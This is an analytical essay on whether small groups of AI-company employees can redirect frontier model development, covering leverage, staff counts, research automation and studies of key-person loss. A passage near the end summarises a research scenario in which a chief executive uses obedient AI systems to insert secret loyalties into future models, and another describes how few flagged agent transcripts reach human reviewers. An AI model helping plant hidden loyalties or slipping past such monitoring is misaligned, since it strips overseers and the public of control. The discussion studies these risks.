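# How a small committed group of employees can redirect a technology development programme

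## The claim and the ways employees can exert influence

A technology development programme is an organised effort, usually by a company or a government, to build a new technical system. Executives, investors and officials normally decide what it builds and who gets to use it. Scientists and engineers on these programmes have sometimes tried to change those decisions by petitioning, resigning or declining a task, and several recent attempts have come from people who work on artificial intelligence (AI). In 2018, for example, Google employees pressed their company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US Defense Department project to analyse drone footage with AI. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites the episode as evidence that AI staff can act as a political force.

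In *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary for the Brookings Institution, the venture capitalist Roy Bahat argued that a small number of committed employees is enough to influence a technology's development. He reasoned that creating anything new takes many people, and an accomplished technologist had once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art AI model. He suggested that employees might use this influence if they feared that their next large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, could cause a disaster.

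Bahat explains this by supply and demand. At companies such as Airbnb, Snowflake and Snap, thousands of people could do most of the jobs. An AI company needs people who can manage clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, know in detail how those chips work, and have a deep feel for the mathematics. Many of them need something like a doctorate, which takes years, so the company cannot quickly fill a shortage by hiring. Standout researchers were earning $5 million or more a year when Bahat wrote, and he called the risk of losing staff "potentially fatal" for AI labs. Haydn Belfield had made a milder version of the case in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), arguing that an employer that depends on highly skilled staff is less able to withstand a failure to reach a deal with them. Belfield also noted that a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning has far more of this power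 than a contractor who does piecework on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

Scarce skills explain why an employer would listen to employees, but not why employees would want something different from what the executives want. Bahat argues that they would because they hear more outside criticism than their leaders do, have less ego at stake in changing their minds, and have less reason to maximise the share price at all costs. He concedes that the line between worker and owner is blurred in AI labs. This concession matters more than he acknowledges, because the employees an AI company most needs to keep are also the ones it pays best, and if it pays them in shares, they have a large financial stake in its success.

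The figure of 100 is hearsay from an unnamed source, and Bahat himself says the number has since grown. It is also a worldwide count, while employees' influence at any one company depends on whether it can do without the particular people who object. Needing a large staff doesn't necessarily make a project easier for a few employees to stop. Any one employee can stop a project that has forty people and cannot spare any of them, but if a project has four hundred and most can cover for each other, five people walking out would only cause some disruption.

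Bahat admits that no single employee may be able to stop the release of a model. Training one can cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and the company's leaders control those budgets. He adds that some employees have resigned after finding that they could not affect their company's direction, and that others will take their place, "often with similar ideas". He seems to mean this as reassurance that the concerns will remain after the employee leaves. But it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, because a resignation does not threaten a company very much if the company can fill the post.

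Bahat heads Bloomberg Beta, an early-stage investment firm. According to Brookings' profile *Roy Bahat*, he also chairs a business roundtable on organised labour and teaches a course on the subject at Berkeley's business school. He reports that executives at AI labs agree with him in private and that staff at several labs confirmed his main argument, though some people who read drafts disagreed with parts of it. Outsiders cannot check those conversations, but they can check whether employees who tried to use this power achieved anything.

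### Exit, voice and refusal

The usual terms for what dissatisfied people can do come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1970) described two responses to a firm, organisation or state that is getting worse. Exit is leaving, and voice is staying to complain, argue and try to put things right. Loyalty makes people more likely to stay and fight. Hirschman (2008) pointed out in *Exit and voice* that a person can use both responses. For example, an engineer might resign and then tell a newspaper why.

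Exit and voice can also work against each other. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railways, where the customers who cared most about good service moved their freight to lorries. The railway had state backing and could tolerate losing them, so their exit did not force it to improve, and the customers who stayed were the least inclined to complain. Similarly, an AI company with plenty of investors' money may easily survive the departure of its most worried researchers, and then face less criticism from the staff who remain.

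Hirschman thought Americans were especially fond of exit. Their ancestors had left Europe without trying to reform it, and most did not intend their departure to improve it. Silicon Valley's version is the "Traitorous Eight", who left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 to found Fairchild Semiconductor. In the Brookings commentary, Bahat puts the founders of Anthropic, who left OpenAI, in the same tradition, and he counts such departures as influence because the new companies put pressure on the old ones. They do, but the eight went on making semiconductors. When employees leave to build much the same thing elsewhere, the old employer suffers and the technology may arrive sooner.

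In a later essay, Hirschman recalled that he had generally treated exit as requiring no sacrifice, except where loyalty held people back, and voice as requiring time, effort and sometimes money. This fits a shopper changing brands better than an employee, who may give up salary, shares and colleagues by leaving. Unlike a shopper, an employee can also stay and refuse to do a particular piece of work. Refusal belongs beside exit and voice because it deprives the employer of something different.

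To illustrate the differences, suppose ten engineers keep an AI company's computing cluster running, which costs $1 million a day whether or not the machines are in use. The company has signed a $20 million contract to adapt its next model for a military customer, and three of the engineers object.

The employees begin with voice and write a memo. Management can spend an afternoon on it, thank them and carry on. The memo puts pressure on management only if it identifies a problem that management had missed, or if it reaches other employees, customers or the press. Belfield observed in *Activism by the AI Community* that tech workers have been adept at mobilising media interest and public support, which is one way to create that pressure.

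Suppose the three resign instead. The other seven keep the cluster going but lose one day in five to faults that their former colleagues used to fix. If replacements need 180 days to learn the job, the company pays for 36 idle days, or $36 million. If it can borrow three engineers from another team, and they learn the job in 15 days, it loses three days, or $3 million. The difference is due to replaceability, meaning how quickly and fully an employer can make up for the loss of a worker.

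Suppose each of the three gives up $1 million by leaving. Their leverage, the cost they can impose on the company divided by the cost to themselves, is then twelve to one if they are hard to replace and one to one if they are easy to replace. Dropping the contract costs the company $20 million, so a threat to resign could rationally persuade it only if they are hard to replace. Even then, management does better to give way only if it thinks the chance that all three will leave is above about 56 per cent (20 divided by 36). This calculation leaves out pride, reputation and the fear of inviting further demands, any of which could change a real decision.

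The three could instead refuse to work on the military version while staying at the company and keeping the cluster running. If one of the other seven can adapt the model, the manager reassigns the work and little changes. If nobody else knows how, the contract is delayed and the company may lose its $20 million, while everything else runs normally. Management can dismiss the three, but doing so would cause the $36 million loss. Unlike employees who resign, they keep their salaries and still hear what the company is planning. Refusal is limited, however, because it affects only work they would have been assigned.

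### Where a few people can hold up a model

How much of this applies to AI depends on how companies build frontier AI systems, those with general capabilities at or near the best available at the time. Staff first gather text, computer code, images and other data, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and decide how much of each kind to use. They then pretrain the model, which can take weeks or months. During pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in the data, and software reduces the errors by adjusting the model's parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine its output.

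Pretraining produces a model that predicts well but is awkward to use. Staff turn it into a product through further training, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to its score on each attempt. All of this training depends on computing infrastructure, including the chips, the network that connects them and the software that divides one job among thousands of machines and restarts it when some of them fail. Testers then measure what the model can do and try to provoke dangerous behaviour. To release the model, the company puts it on servers, sets the terms of use and chooses who gets access. Companies overlap these stages and repeat some of them.

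A few people can hold up the rest when other work has to wait for theirs and nobody else can do it. Many people can share the work of gathering data, so one absence seldom stops it. A large pretraining run is more vulnerable because it ties up many machines, and when it goes wrong, only a handful of engineers may be able to tell whether the fault lies in the data, the mathematics or the hardware. Timing also matters a lot, because those engineers have less influence over the company in the month after the run ends.

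Influence over testing and release depends more on formal authority than on rare skills. If company rules require a safety team to approve a model, that team can delay its release. The team keeps this power only as long as executives respect the procedure, since they can rewrite the rules or give the decision to somebody else. None of these employees can withdraw a model that customers already use, so the company keeps earning money from it while the next one is delayed.

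### What counts as redirection

Employees redirect an organisation's work when their action leads to a change that would not otherwise have happened in what it builds, when, for whom or under what rules. They can show power without doing this. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped to restore their dismissed chief executive by threatening to leave en masse, which Bahat cites as proof of their strength. The episode changed who ran the company, but it may not have changed what the company built.

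The most complete form of redirection is cancellation, in which the organisation abandons a project or contract, though another organisation may still take it up. A delay keeps the plan but moves the date. Its value depends on what happens in the meantime, since people might fix a fault or a competitor might finish first. Limits on use let the system go ahead but bar certain customers or purposes, as when a company sells a model to an army for translation and forbids its use in choosing targets.

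Employees can also win a change in company policy that governs later projects, such as a review board or a promise not to punish people who report dangers. Executives can usually undo such a policy on their own. Laws, regulations and treaties are harder to undo and also bind competitors. AI workers' activism has figured in the debate over an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*. It is hard to say what the workers contributed, because many governments and campaigners also take part in that debate.

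Cases as different as a weapons laboratory and a software company need a common set of questions if anyone is to compare them. Five will do:

1. What did the employees demand? Anyone can check later whether a company dropped a contract. A call for "responsible" technology gives the employer room to claim that it has already complied.
2. How many acted, out of how many? Three hundred signatures are most of a laboratory of 400 and under one per cent of a company of 40,000. The smaller team that does the disputed work may be the better comparison, as with the three engineers in ten.
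3. What cost did they threaten? It might be lost staff, stalled work or bad publicity, and it counts for more if the employer had no easy way to absorb it.
4. What changed, and for how long? A company may announce a limit in the week of a protest and drop it two years later, when the people who fought for it have gone.
5. What else could explain the change? If the military customer in the invented example had already cut its budget, the company would have lost the contract with or without the three engineers.

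The fifth question is usually the hardest to answer, because executives have reason to deny that they gave in to pressure and campaigners have reason to claim that they did. Records of the decision can help. If none survive, it can help to look at what similar organisations did at the same time without staff protests.

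## How many people it takes to build a frontier AI system

Bahat got his figure of 100 people worldwide from a technologist, and whether it is plausible depends on whom that technologist was counting. An AI company's staff includes scientists, salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Its research and engineering staff is smaller, but still includes people who build the app or the billing system and never work on a model. A company's paper about a model credits a group of contributors, who may be most of its technical staff or a small part of it. Only some of those contributors have know-how that the company could not replace within months.

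These numbers are easy to confuse. The size of the whole staff matters for a petition, because executives and journalists will compare the number of signatures with it. The effect of a walkout or a refusal to do certain work depends on how many people have the scarce know-how. Outsiders know least about that number because companies do not publish it.

### Whom the developers credit

OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), a paper with 31 authors. Contributor lists soon grew much longer, as in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), Google's *Gemini* (2023), Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The counts below are rounded, except for GPT-3's, because companies sometimes add names after publication.

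| Model | Developer | Year of report | People credited | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 31 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | about 280 | 9 |
| Gemini 1.0 | Google | 2023 | about 1,350 | 44 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 2024 | more than 500 | more than 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | about 200 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Google | 2025 | about 3,300 | 106 |

Google credited about sixteen times as many people for Gemini 2.5 as DeepSeek did for a competitive model the year before. Much of that gap must come from how generously each company gives credit, so these counts are not a reliable measure of the labour a model requires. Some of the difference is probably real, though. Google's models handle sound and video as well as text, and Google builds them into many products. DeepSeek could also learn from what others had published, and catching up with the frontier takes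 fewer people than advancing it.

The lists also treat unequal contributions alike. Meta says that its core contributors worked on Llama 3 for at least two thirds of the project, while its other contributors worked on it for at least one fifth. If 200 of 500 listed people were core contributors, and everybody worked only the minimum for their group, the 200 would have supplied the labour of about 133 full-time people and the other 300 the labour of 60, for a total of about 193. Hours are also a poor guide to importance. Somebody who spent two weeks finding the fault that was ruining a training run may have mattered more than somebody who cleaned data for a year.

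Other people did necessary work but are not named. At the end of its GPT-4 report, OpenAI thanks the staff it has not listed, including those in finance, legal and recruiting. Many companies also pay outside firms to find people who label data or grade a model's answers. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reports that xAI was advertising 27 jobs in human data work, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated openings for labellers. These three companies also need such labour, but tend to outsource it or hire for it less visibly.

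DeepSeek marks the names of contributors who have since left. They still know how the company built the model, but it can no longer rely on their help. A worldwide count of people with this knowledge should therefore include former employees. A rival could hire them, and their old employer might try to rehire them during a dispute.

Adding the lists together would also not give a total for the industry, because the same people work on one model after another and would be counted more than once. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025 and Google released 12, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field.

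GPT-4's contributor list is more useful than most for judging employees' power, because OpenAI sorted the names by task. One heading is "training run babysitting", which means watching a run and stepping in when something breaks. But even from this heading, readers cannot tell how many colleagues listed under other headings could have done this work.

### From headcount to a core team

A company's total staff is only slightly easier to count. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, the month before it released GPT-4, and 770 later that year. Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees over the same year.

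The roughly 280 people credited for work on GPT-4 equal 75 per cent of OpenAI's February staff, but only 36 per cent of its staff later in the year. Both percentages are probably somewhat high, since OpenAI may have credited people who had already left. If twenty of the 280 could diagnose a failing training run, they would be 7 per cent of the credited team, 5 per cent of the company in February and under 3 per cent by the end of the year. If the company grew to 5,000 people and still relied on the same twenty, they would be 0.4 per cent of it and could hold up a run just as effectively.

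A company's growth is a poor guide to whether a small group can stop its work, because hiring a thousand salespeople does not add anyone who can repair a cluster. The new hires do make a protest by twenty engineers look much smaller, and their pay may depend on having the next model to sell.

Up-to-date headcounts are hard to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compiles a database of AI companies' staff numbers from company statements and press reports. It tries to count full-time, permanent employees, but warns that its sources do not measure them consistently. For a company such as Google, it counts the main AI division, so it may omit support staff of the kind it includes for OpenAI. Because revenue has been reported more often than headcount, Epoch AI estimated revenue per employee by assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept hiring at the average rate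 of the previous six months. If a company last reported 4,000 staff and had been growing by 50 per cent every six months, this method would give an estimate of 6,000 half a year later, even if hiring had slowed and the company employed only 4,400.

In early March 2026, research made up 12 per cent of the advertised job openings at Anthropic and 7 per cent of those at OpenAI, by Denain and Hutcheson's count. Sales and related work made up 31 per cent at Anthropic and 28 per cent at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3 per cent of its total, which implies about 700 openings, including about 50 in research.

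Job advertisements do not show how many people a company employs or will hire, and one listing for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none. A low share of research listings could mean that the company has all the researchers it wants, recruits the best ones privately, or is expanding its sales staff faster. But if hiring follows these advertisements, researchers will become a smaller minority in both companies, and anyone who judges a future protest by the share of staff who sign will underestimate researchers' influence.

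### Pay as evidence of scarcity

The high pay of top AI researchers suggests that companies cannot easily replace them. In mid-2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's rivals were trying to keep elite researchers with "sky-high pay and strict noncompetes" (contracts that stop people from working for a competitor for some time after they leave). In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that bidding that year pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and concludes that the shortage of such researchers gives them enormous leverage over their employers.

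The packages are very unequal, however. In July 2026 Anthropic was recruiting specialists to stop its models from giving out harmful information. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) put their salaries in the mid to upper $200,000s. A researcher with $100 million spread over four years would earn $25 million a year, about 90 times as much as a specialist on $275,000. This suggests that companies consider top researchers very scarce and hire other staff in a more ordinary labour market. Yet pay may not reflect influence, since the specialist might still be able to delay a release if company rules require her approval.

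High pay can also reflect the size of the budget a researcher affects. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on computing and infrastructure at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A researcher who found a way to do the same work with 1 per cent less computing would save the company about $400 million a year, so it would still gain if it paid her $100 million. But her salary would not show that she could stop the work, because if she left, the company would pay more for the same results and carry on building models.

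Pay also affects both sides of the leverage calculation. In this example, she can cost her employer $400 million a year. If she would forfeit $100 million in unpaid shares by leaving, her leverage over that year is four to one, compared with twelve to one for the three engineers in the earlier example. Noncompetes make leaving even more expensive.

Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. American companies therefore have fewer newcomers to fill vacancies. But these figures cover the whole profession, and few of its members have ever run a frontier training job, so they don't show whether the pool of possible replacements for top staff has shrunk.

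OpenAI, at least, was willing to lose some technical staff. At the start of October 2026, it fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi takes the firings as a sign of how much dissent the company will tolerate.

### Whether 100 is a believable number

The figure of 100 is far too low if it means the number of people who have worked on frontier models. OpenAI credited nearly 300 people on GPT-4 alone, and other companies in the United States and China have since built comparable systems. If only one in five of the people credited on GPT-4, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 understood how to reproduce the main parts, that would still be about 200 people.

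The number is more believable if the technologist meant people who could lead such a project from start to finish, choosing the data and the design, spotting a bad training run early and knowing which problems to ignore. There could easily be only 100 such people, or 300, since nobody has a way of counting them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks a dozen top researchers could force an AI company to negotiate by threatening to leave, because good ones are "nearly irreplaceable". He offers no staff records to support that figure, so it is as much an educated guess as the 100.

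The number of people needed to build a system differs from the number needed to stop it. Suppose a project depends on eight kinds of expertise and employs forty people, five with each kind. The company needs at least eight of them to keep every part going. The project stops if all five people in any one speciality withdraw, whatever the other thirty-five think. In general, if *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on are the numbers of people who can do each essential job, the expert team has *k*₁ + *k*₂ + … members, and the smallest group that can stop the project has as many members as the smallest *k*.

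The number of objectors is a poor guide to their power, which depends heavily on who they are. If five of the forty object and they are scattered at random, the chance that all five share a speciality is about 1 in 82,000. Four specialists in one field and one in another will cause trouble but stop nothing. Real objectors are not scattered at random, since close colleagues talk to each other and see the same worrying results. A company can protect itself quite cheaply by finding its smallest speciality and training two more people in it.

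Stopping work on one model need not leave a company's machines idle. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, an unreleased model that it suspected of having critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing its researchers used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that increased work on other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. Security rules caused the drop, but if employees refused to work on one model, management might move the machines to another just as quickly. In that case the refusal could still delay the model, but the company would not be paying for idle machines.

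### How much of the research machines now do

All these counts are based on people doing the work. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development is done by its model, Claude. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work in August was at AL3 or above, so at least 64 per cent must have been at AL3. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

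To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation.

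Having Claude grade Claude is circular because the evaluator may share the investigator's mistakes. If both tend to overrate what AI did, comparing their answers will not reveal it. Written records also leave out some of the most valuable human work. A senior researcher who talks a team out of a bad experiment over lunch may save a month and leave no trace in Slack. Some tasks also matter far more than others, so a quarter of the work may not account for a quarter of what makes a model good.

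Earlier, Anthropic had surveyed its staff on their use of its models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the company's risk report of February 2026 and concluded that its survey results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. The September index is better because it draws on records as well as opinion, but outsiders still have to take Anthropic's word for most of it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees, which may allow them to check the index.

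OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for every day of human labour. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing a program.) The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over a year of 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000, which is over half the salary of one of Anthropic's specialists. These figures count managers and support staff as researchers. An agent's working day also measures only running time, so three days of an agent's effort may be worth much less than one day of a good engineer's.

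OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Yet over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

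The most telling evidence about replaceability in OpenAI's account is that researchers now ask their colleagues for less technical help. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments would not run. Attendance has fallen in 2026, one team has stopped holding sessions, and fewer people post questions in one of the main internal help channels. Staff say that the agents are very good at troubleshooting the research infrastructure. Employees build up that knowledge over years inside one company, and it should make them hard to replace. The evidence is partly anecdotal, and the hardest faults may still go to the same few engineers. But veterans lose some leverage if newcomers can get answers from an agent that only veterans used to have.

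METR has since studied the effect on the pace of development, and its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to internal data and interviews. In their report of 5 November, they estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with wide uncertainty. If the contributions simply add together, Anthropic's pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI.

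Anthropic's staff felt a much larger difference, with some estimating in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. It also found that researchers were using the models mainly as assistants, and that fully autonomous contributions were still a small part of the work, though likely to grow soon. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public report, so readers must rely more on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the cuts as a way to avoid showing others how to go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions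 matched his own, including that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

### Whether automation makes employees stronger or weaker

One argument is that automation will make the remaining people more powerful. Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and The Decoder, a news site, reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This fits a pattern computer scientists call Amdahl's Law, in which the parts of a job that machines cannot do take up a growing share of the total time as machines speed up the rest.

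Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 of them spent on work that AI can do ten times faster. AI cuts those 90 days to nine, but the ten days of human work remain, so the project now takes 19 days. Human work now takes up more than half of the schedule, up from a tenth. If the people who do it refuse for a day, they delay the project by about 5 per cent of its length rather than 1 per cent. If the company also employs fewer people by then, fewer colleagues can step in for anyone who refuses.

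The opposite argument is that individual employees can be replaced. Code review may slow down everything at Anthropic, but one reviewer who refuses to do it achieves little if a thousand engineers could do it competently. Automation can also shorten the time a replacement needs to learn a difficult job, and OpenAI's empty office hours suggest this is already happening.

These effects work against each other in the example of the three engineers. Their departure costs the company $36 million if replacements need 180 days to learn the job. If AI doubles the value of a day's work on the cluster, the same delay costs $72 million and the engineers' leverage doubles. But if AI agents also help replacements learn the job in 30 days, the loss falls to $12 million, so the company will keep its $20 million contract.

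Which effect is stronger will therefore vary from job to job. An engineer who keeps a cluster running depends on knowledge that agents are beginning to supply. A research leader whose main contribution is choosing the right experiments is harder to replace for now, because OpenAI's agents do very little high-level planning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives some idea of how fast this can change. On CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, AI systems succeeded roughly 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a published result is much easier than building a frontier model, however, since companies keep their best methods secret. Stanford HAI reports that the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 did not release the training code. This secrecy protects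 the people who know the methods, at least until their employer gives an AI system access to the same code.

People who supervise AI agents may also gain a new kind of influence, though there could be very few of them. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and only about 50 of the highest-priority cases reached a person, according to Mint. Whoever reads those cases may see dangers that nobody else in the company does, and can raise the alarm. But automated systems select the cases, and management could give the job to someone else.

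Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, and that an economy needs a broad workforce. This dependence spreads power, since a leader who loses too many people's cooperation can no longer act. If companies and governments no longer needed human workers, an AI workforce loyal to one person would remove that limit and could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective.

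Forethought, a research organisation, applies the argument to AI companies too. In one of its scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace senior engineers. Some engineers want it to obey ethical constraints, but management persuades the company that these would harm productivity, and the system follows any legal instruction. A chief executive could later use a workforce of these systems to build secret loyalties into the next generation of models without any human employee knowing, so none could refuse or tell a newspaper.

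This danger depends on AI far more capable than anything available when Forethought wrote, and such systems could be able to refuse orders when employees no longer can. Forethought recommends that developers train research systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get round security or insert a secret loyalty, and that several independent groups test whether the systems keep to those rules. If the training worked, these refusals would be much more dependable than a frightened employee's. But an executive who controls the training can change the rules, and he has no such control over his engineers' consciences. The safeguard would therefore have to come from outside the company or from staff with enough leverage to defend it, and automation threatens that leverage.

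On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander therefore urges employees who want to use their influence, whether by organising or by leaving, to do so soon. He says self-improving AI could start to make them obsolete "as soon as next year", and they may never have as much leverage again.

Alexander's deadline is early, judging by what the companies report. A straight line through Anthropic's two figures for the share of work that Claude leads would reach 100 per cent in early 2028, close to the date OpenAI has set for an automated researcher. Two points can't show the shape of a curve, so growth could be faster or slower. Even at 100 per cent on that measure, a person would still be supervising every task, so some employees' leverage should survive past Alexander's deadline.

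Employees could lose much of their leverage well before AI can do a whole job. To resist a threat to quit, an employer needs only to believe that the remaining staff, with the help of AI agents, could cover for the people who leave. If AI has doubled each researcher's output, a company that loses half its researchers can in principle keep up its old pace. It would still fall behind rivals that kept all of theirs, and fear of that might persuade management to negotiate. If staff at several companies acted at once, each company would have less reason to fear falling behind, which would make a slowdown easier to accept but also weaken the threat to leave.

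## What a project loses when key people leave

A company's own history is a poor guide to how much a departure harmed it. People often leave because a project is already failing, or wait until their part of it is finished, so the project's later results reflect more than their absence. Economists address this by studying people who left their teams for reasons unrelated to the work, usually because they died suddenly or a government expelled them.

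### Deaths and dismissals

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died suddenly while still active in research. The sample had 5,267 pairs of star and coauthor, an average of 47 per star. They compared these coauthors with similar scientists whose star collaborators had not died. The coauthors who had lost a star published 5 to 8 per cent less, adjusted for the standing of the journals, and their output never recovered. The drop took three or four years to show clearly, perhaps because coauthors could still draw on the star's last ideas and existing grants.

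The fall of 5 to 8 per cent affected 47 people at once. If they were about equally productive, their combined loss equalled the output of two to four of them, in addition to the loss of the star's own output.

Losing the star's ideas seems to have hurt the coauthors more than losing the star's connections. Those whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost 12.2 per cent. Coauthors at the star's institution lost no more than those elsewhere, and coauthors of the stars with the most grant money lost no more than coauthors of other stars.

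Inventors suffer in a similar way when a collaborator dies. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012. Eight years after an inventor's early death, co-inventors earned 4 per cent less and their citation-weighted patents were down 15 per cent. A 2015 version of the paper covered 4,714 deaths. Jaravel and colleagues attribute the loss to close-knit teams, whose members become more valuable to each other as they gain experience together. A company can hire a replacement with the same skills, but that person will lack the shared experience.

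The Nazi government began dismissing scientists in 1933. However, *Peer Effects in Science*, by the economist Fabian Waldinger, found that the professors who kept their posts published as much as before, even when they lost very good colleagues from their own department. An early version of the paper found, though, that professors depended heavily on a strong network of coauthors, and that doctoral students did worse when the quality of their department fell.

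The dismissals still greatly reduced the output of whole departments. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares them with the damage that wartime bombing did to university buildings. Losing a tenth of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output normally varies), and the effect was lasting. Losing a tenth of its buildings and equipment lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily. The loss of star scientists reduced output much more. The two papers are consistent, because a department loses the work of the people it dismisses even if their colleagues remain as productive as before.

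The best evidence on ordinary jobs comes from pay. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, studied about 34,000 unexpected deaths in German firms with fewer than 30 employees. They had no figures for output, so they looked at what the firms paid the remaining staff. Those workers' earnings rose by about 0.6 per cent in the year after the death, with the gains going mainly to people in the same occupation as the dead colleague. This suggests that the workers who died were hard to replace, since a firm that could easily hire someone else would have no reason to pay its remaining staff more.

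Jäger and colleagues use these raises and the firms' success in keeping staff to estimate that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 per cent of a year's salary. In surveys, employers usually put the cost at about one month's pay. The cost is higher where few people on the local job market have the skill. When a manager or specialist died, co-workers in other occupations earned less, which suggests that their work was worth less without that person.

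So the losses are large when the person was a star or a close collaborator, and small when the person merely worked nearby. An AI research team probably has more in common with a close-knit team of inventors than with a university department of the 1930s. But the German figures don't apply directly to the three cluster engineers in the earlier example, where the cost of finding a replacement matters much less than the work that stops in the meantime. Even at 278 per cent of salary, replacing somebody on $275,000 costs only about $765,000, while the company loses $12 million in idle machine time for each engineer who leaves.

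A resignation may disrupt a project less than a death, because an engineer who resigns can write notes for a successor. But when ten people resign together, the project also loses some of the people who would have covered for the others. Jäger and colleagues find that each additional hire costs more as a firm hires faster, so replacing ten people at once should cost more than ten times as much as replacing one.

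Losing a leading figure can also benefit a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) reports that after a star scientist dies, collaborators publish less in the star's field and outsiders publish markedly more. In a working-paper version covering 452 deaths, Azoulay and colleagues put the outsiders' increase at 8.6 per cent and found that their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. A departure might change a company's research as well as slow it down. But outsiders can enter an academic field whenever they like, whereas management chooses who takes over a research team.

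### When people leave for another company

Eight men left Shockley Semiconductor in September 1957. They wanted to make silicon transistors, but William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, had turned the company towards a more difficult device called the four-layer diode. His company never had a commercial success, and its owner sold it in 1960. The eight, backed by Fairchild Camera and Instrument, were selling transistors by 1958, and a year later they had the planar process, the manufacturing method that made integrated circuits practical. Their departure moved the work to a rival, where it almost certainly went faster. It is less certain how much their exit hurt Shockley, because he might have failed with the diode even if they had stayed.

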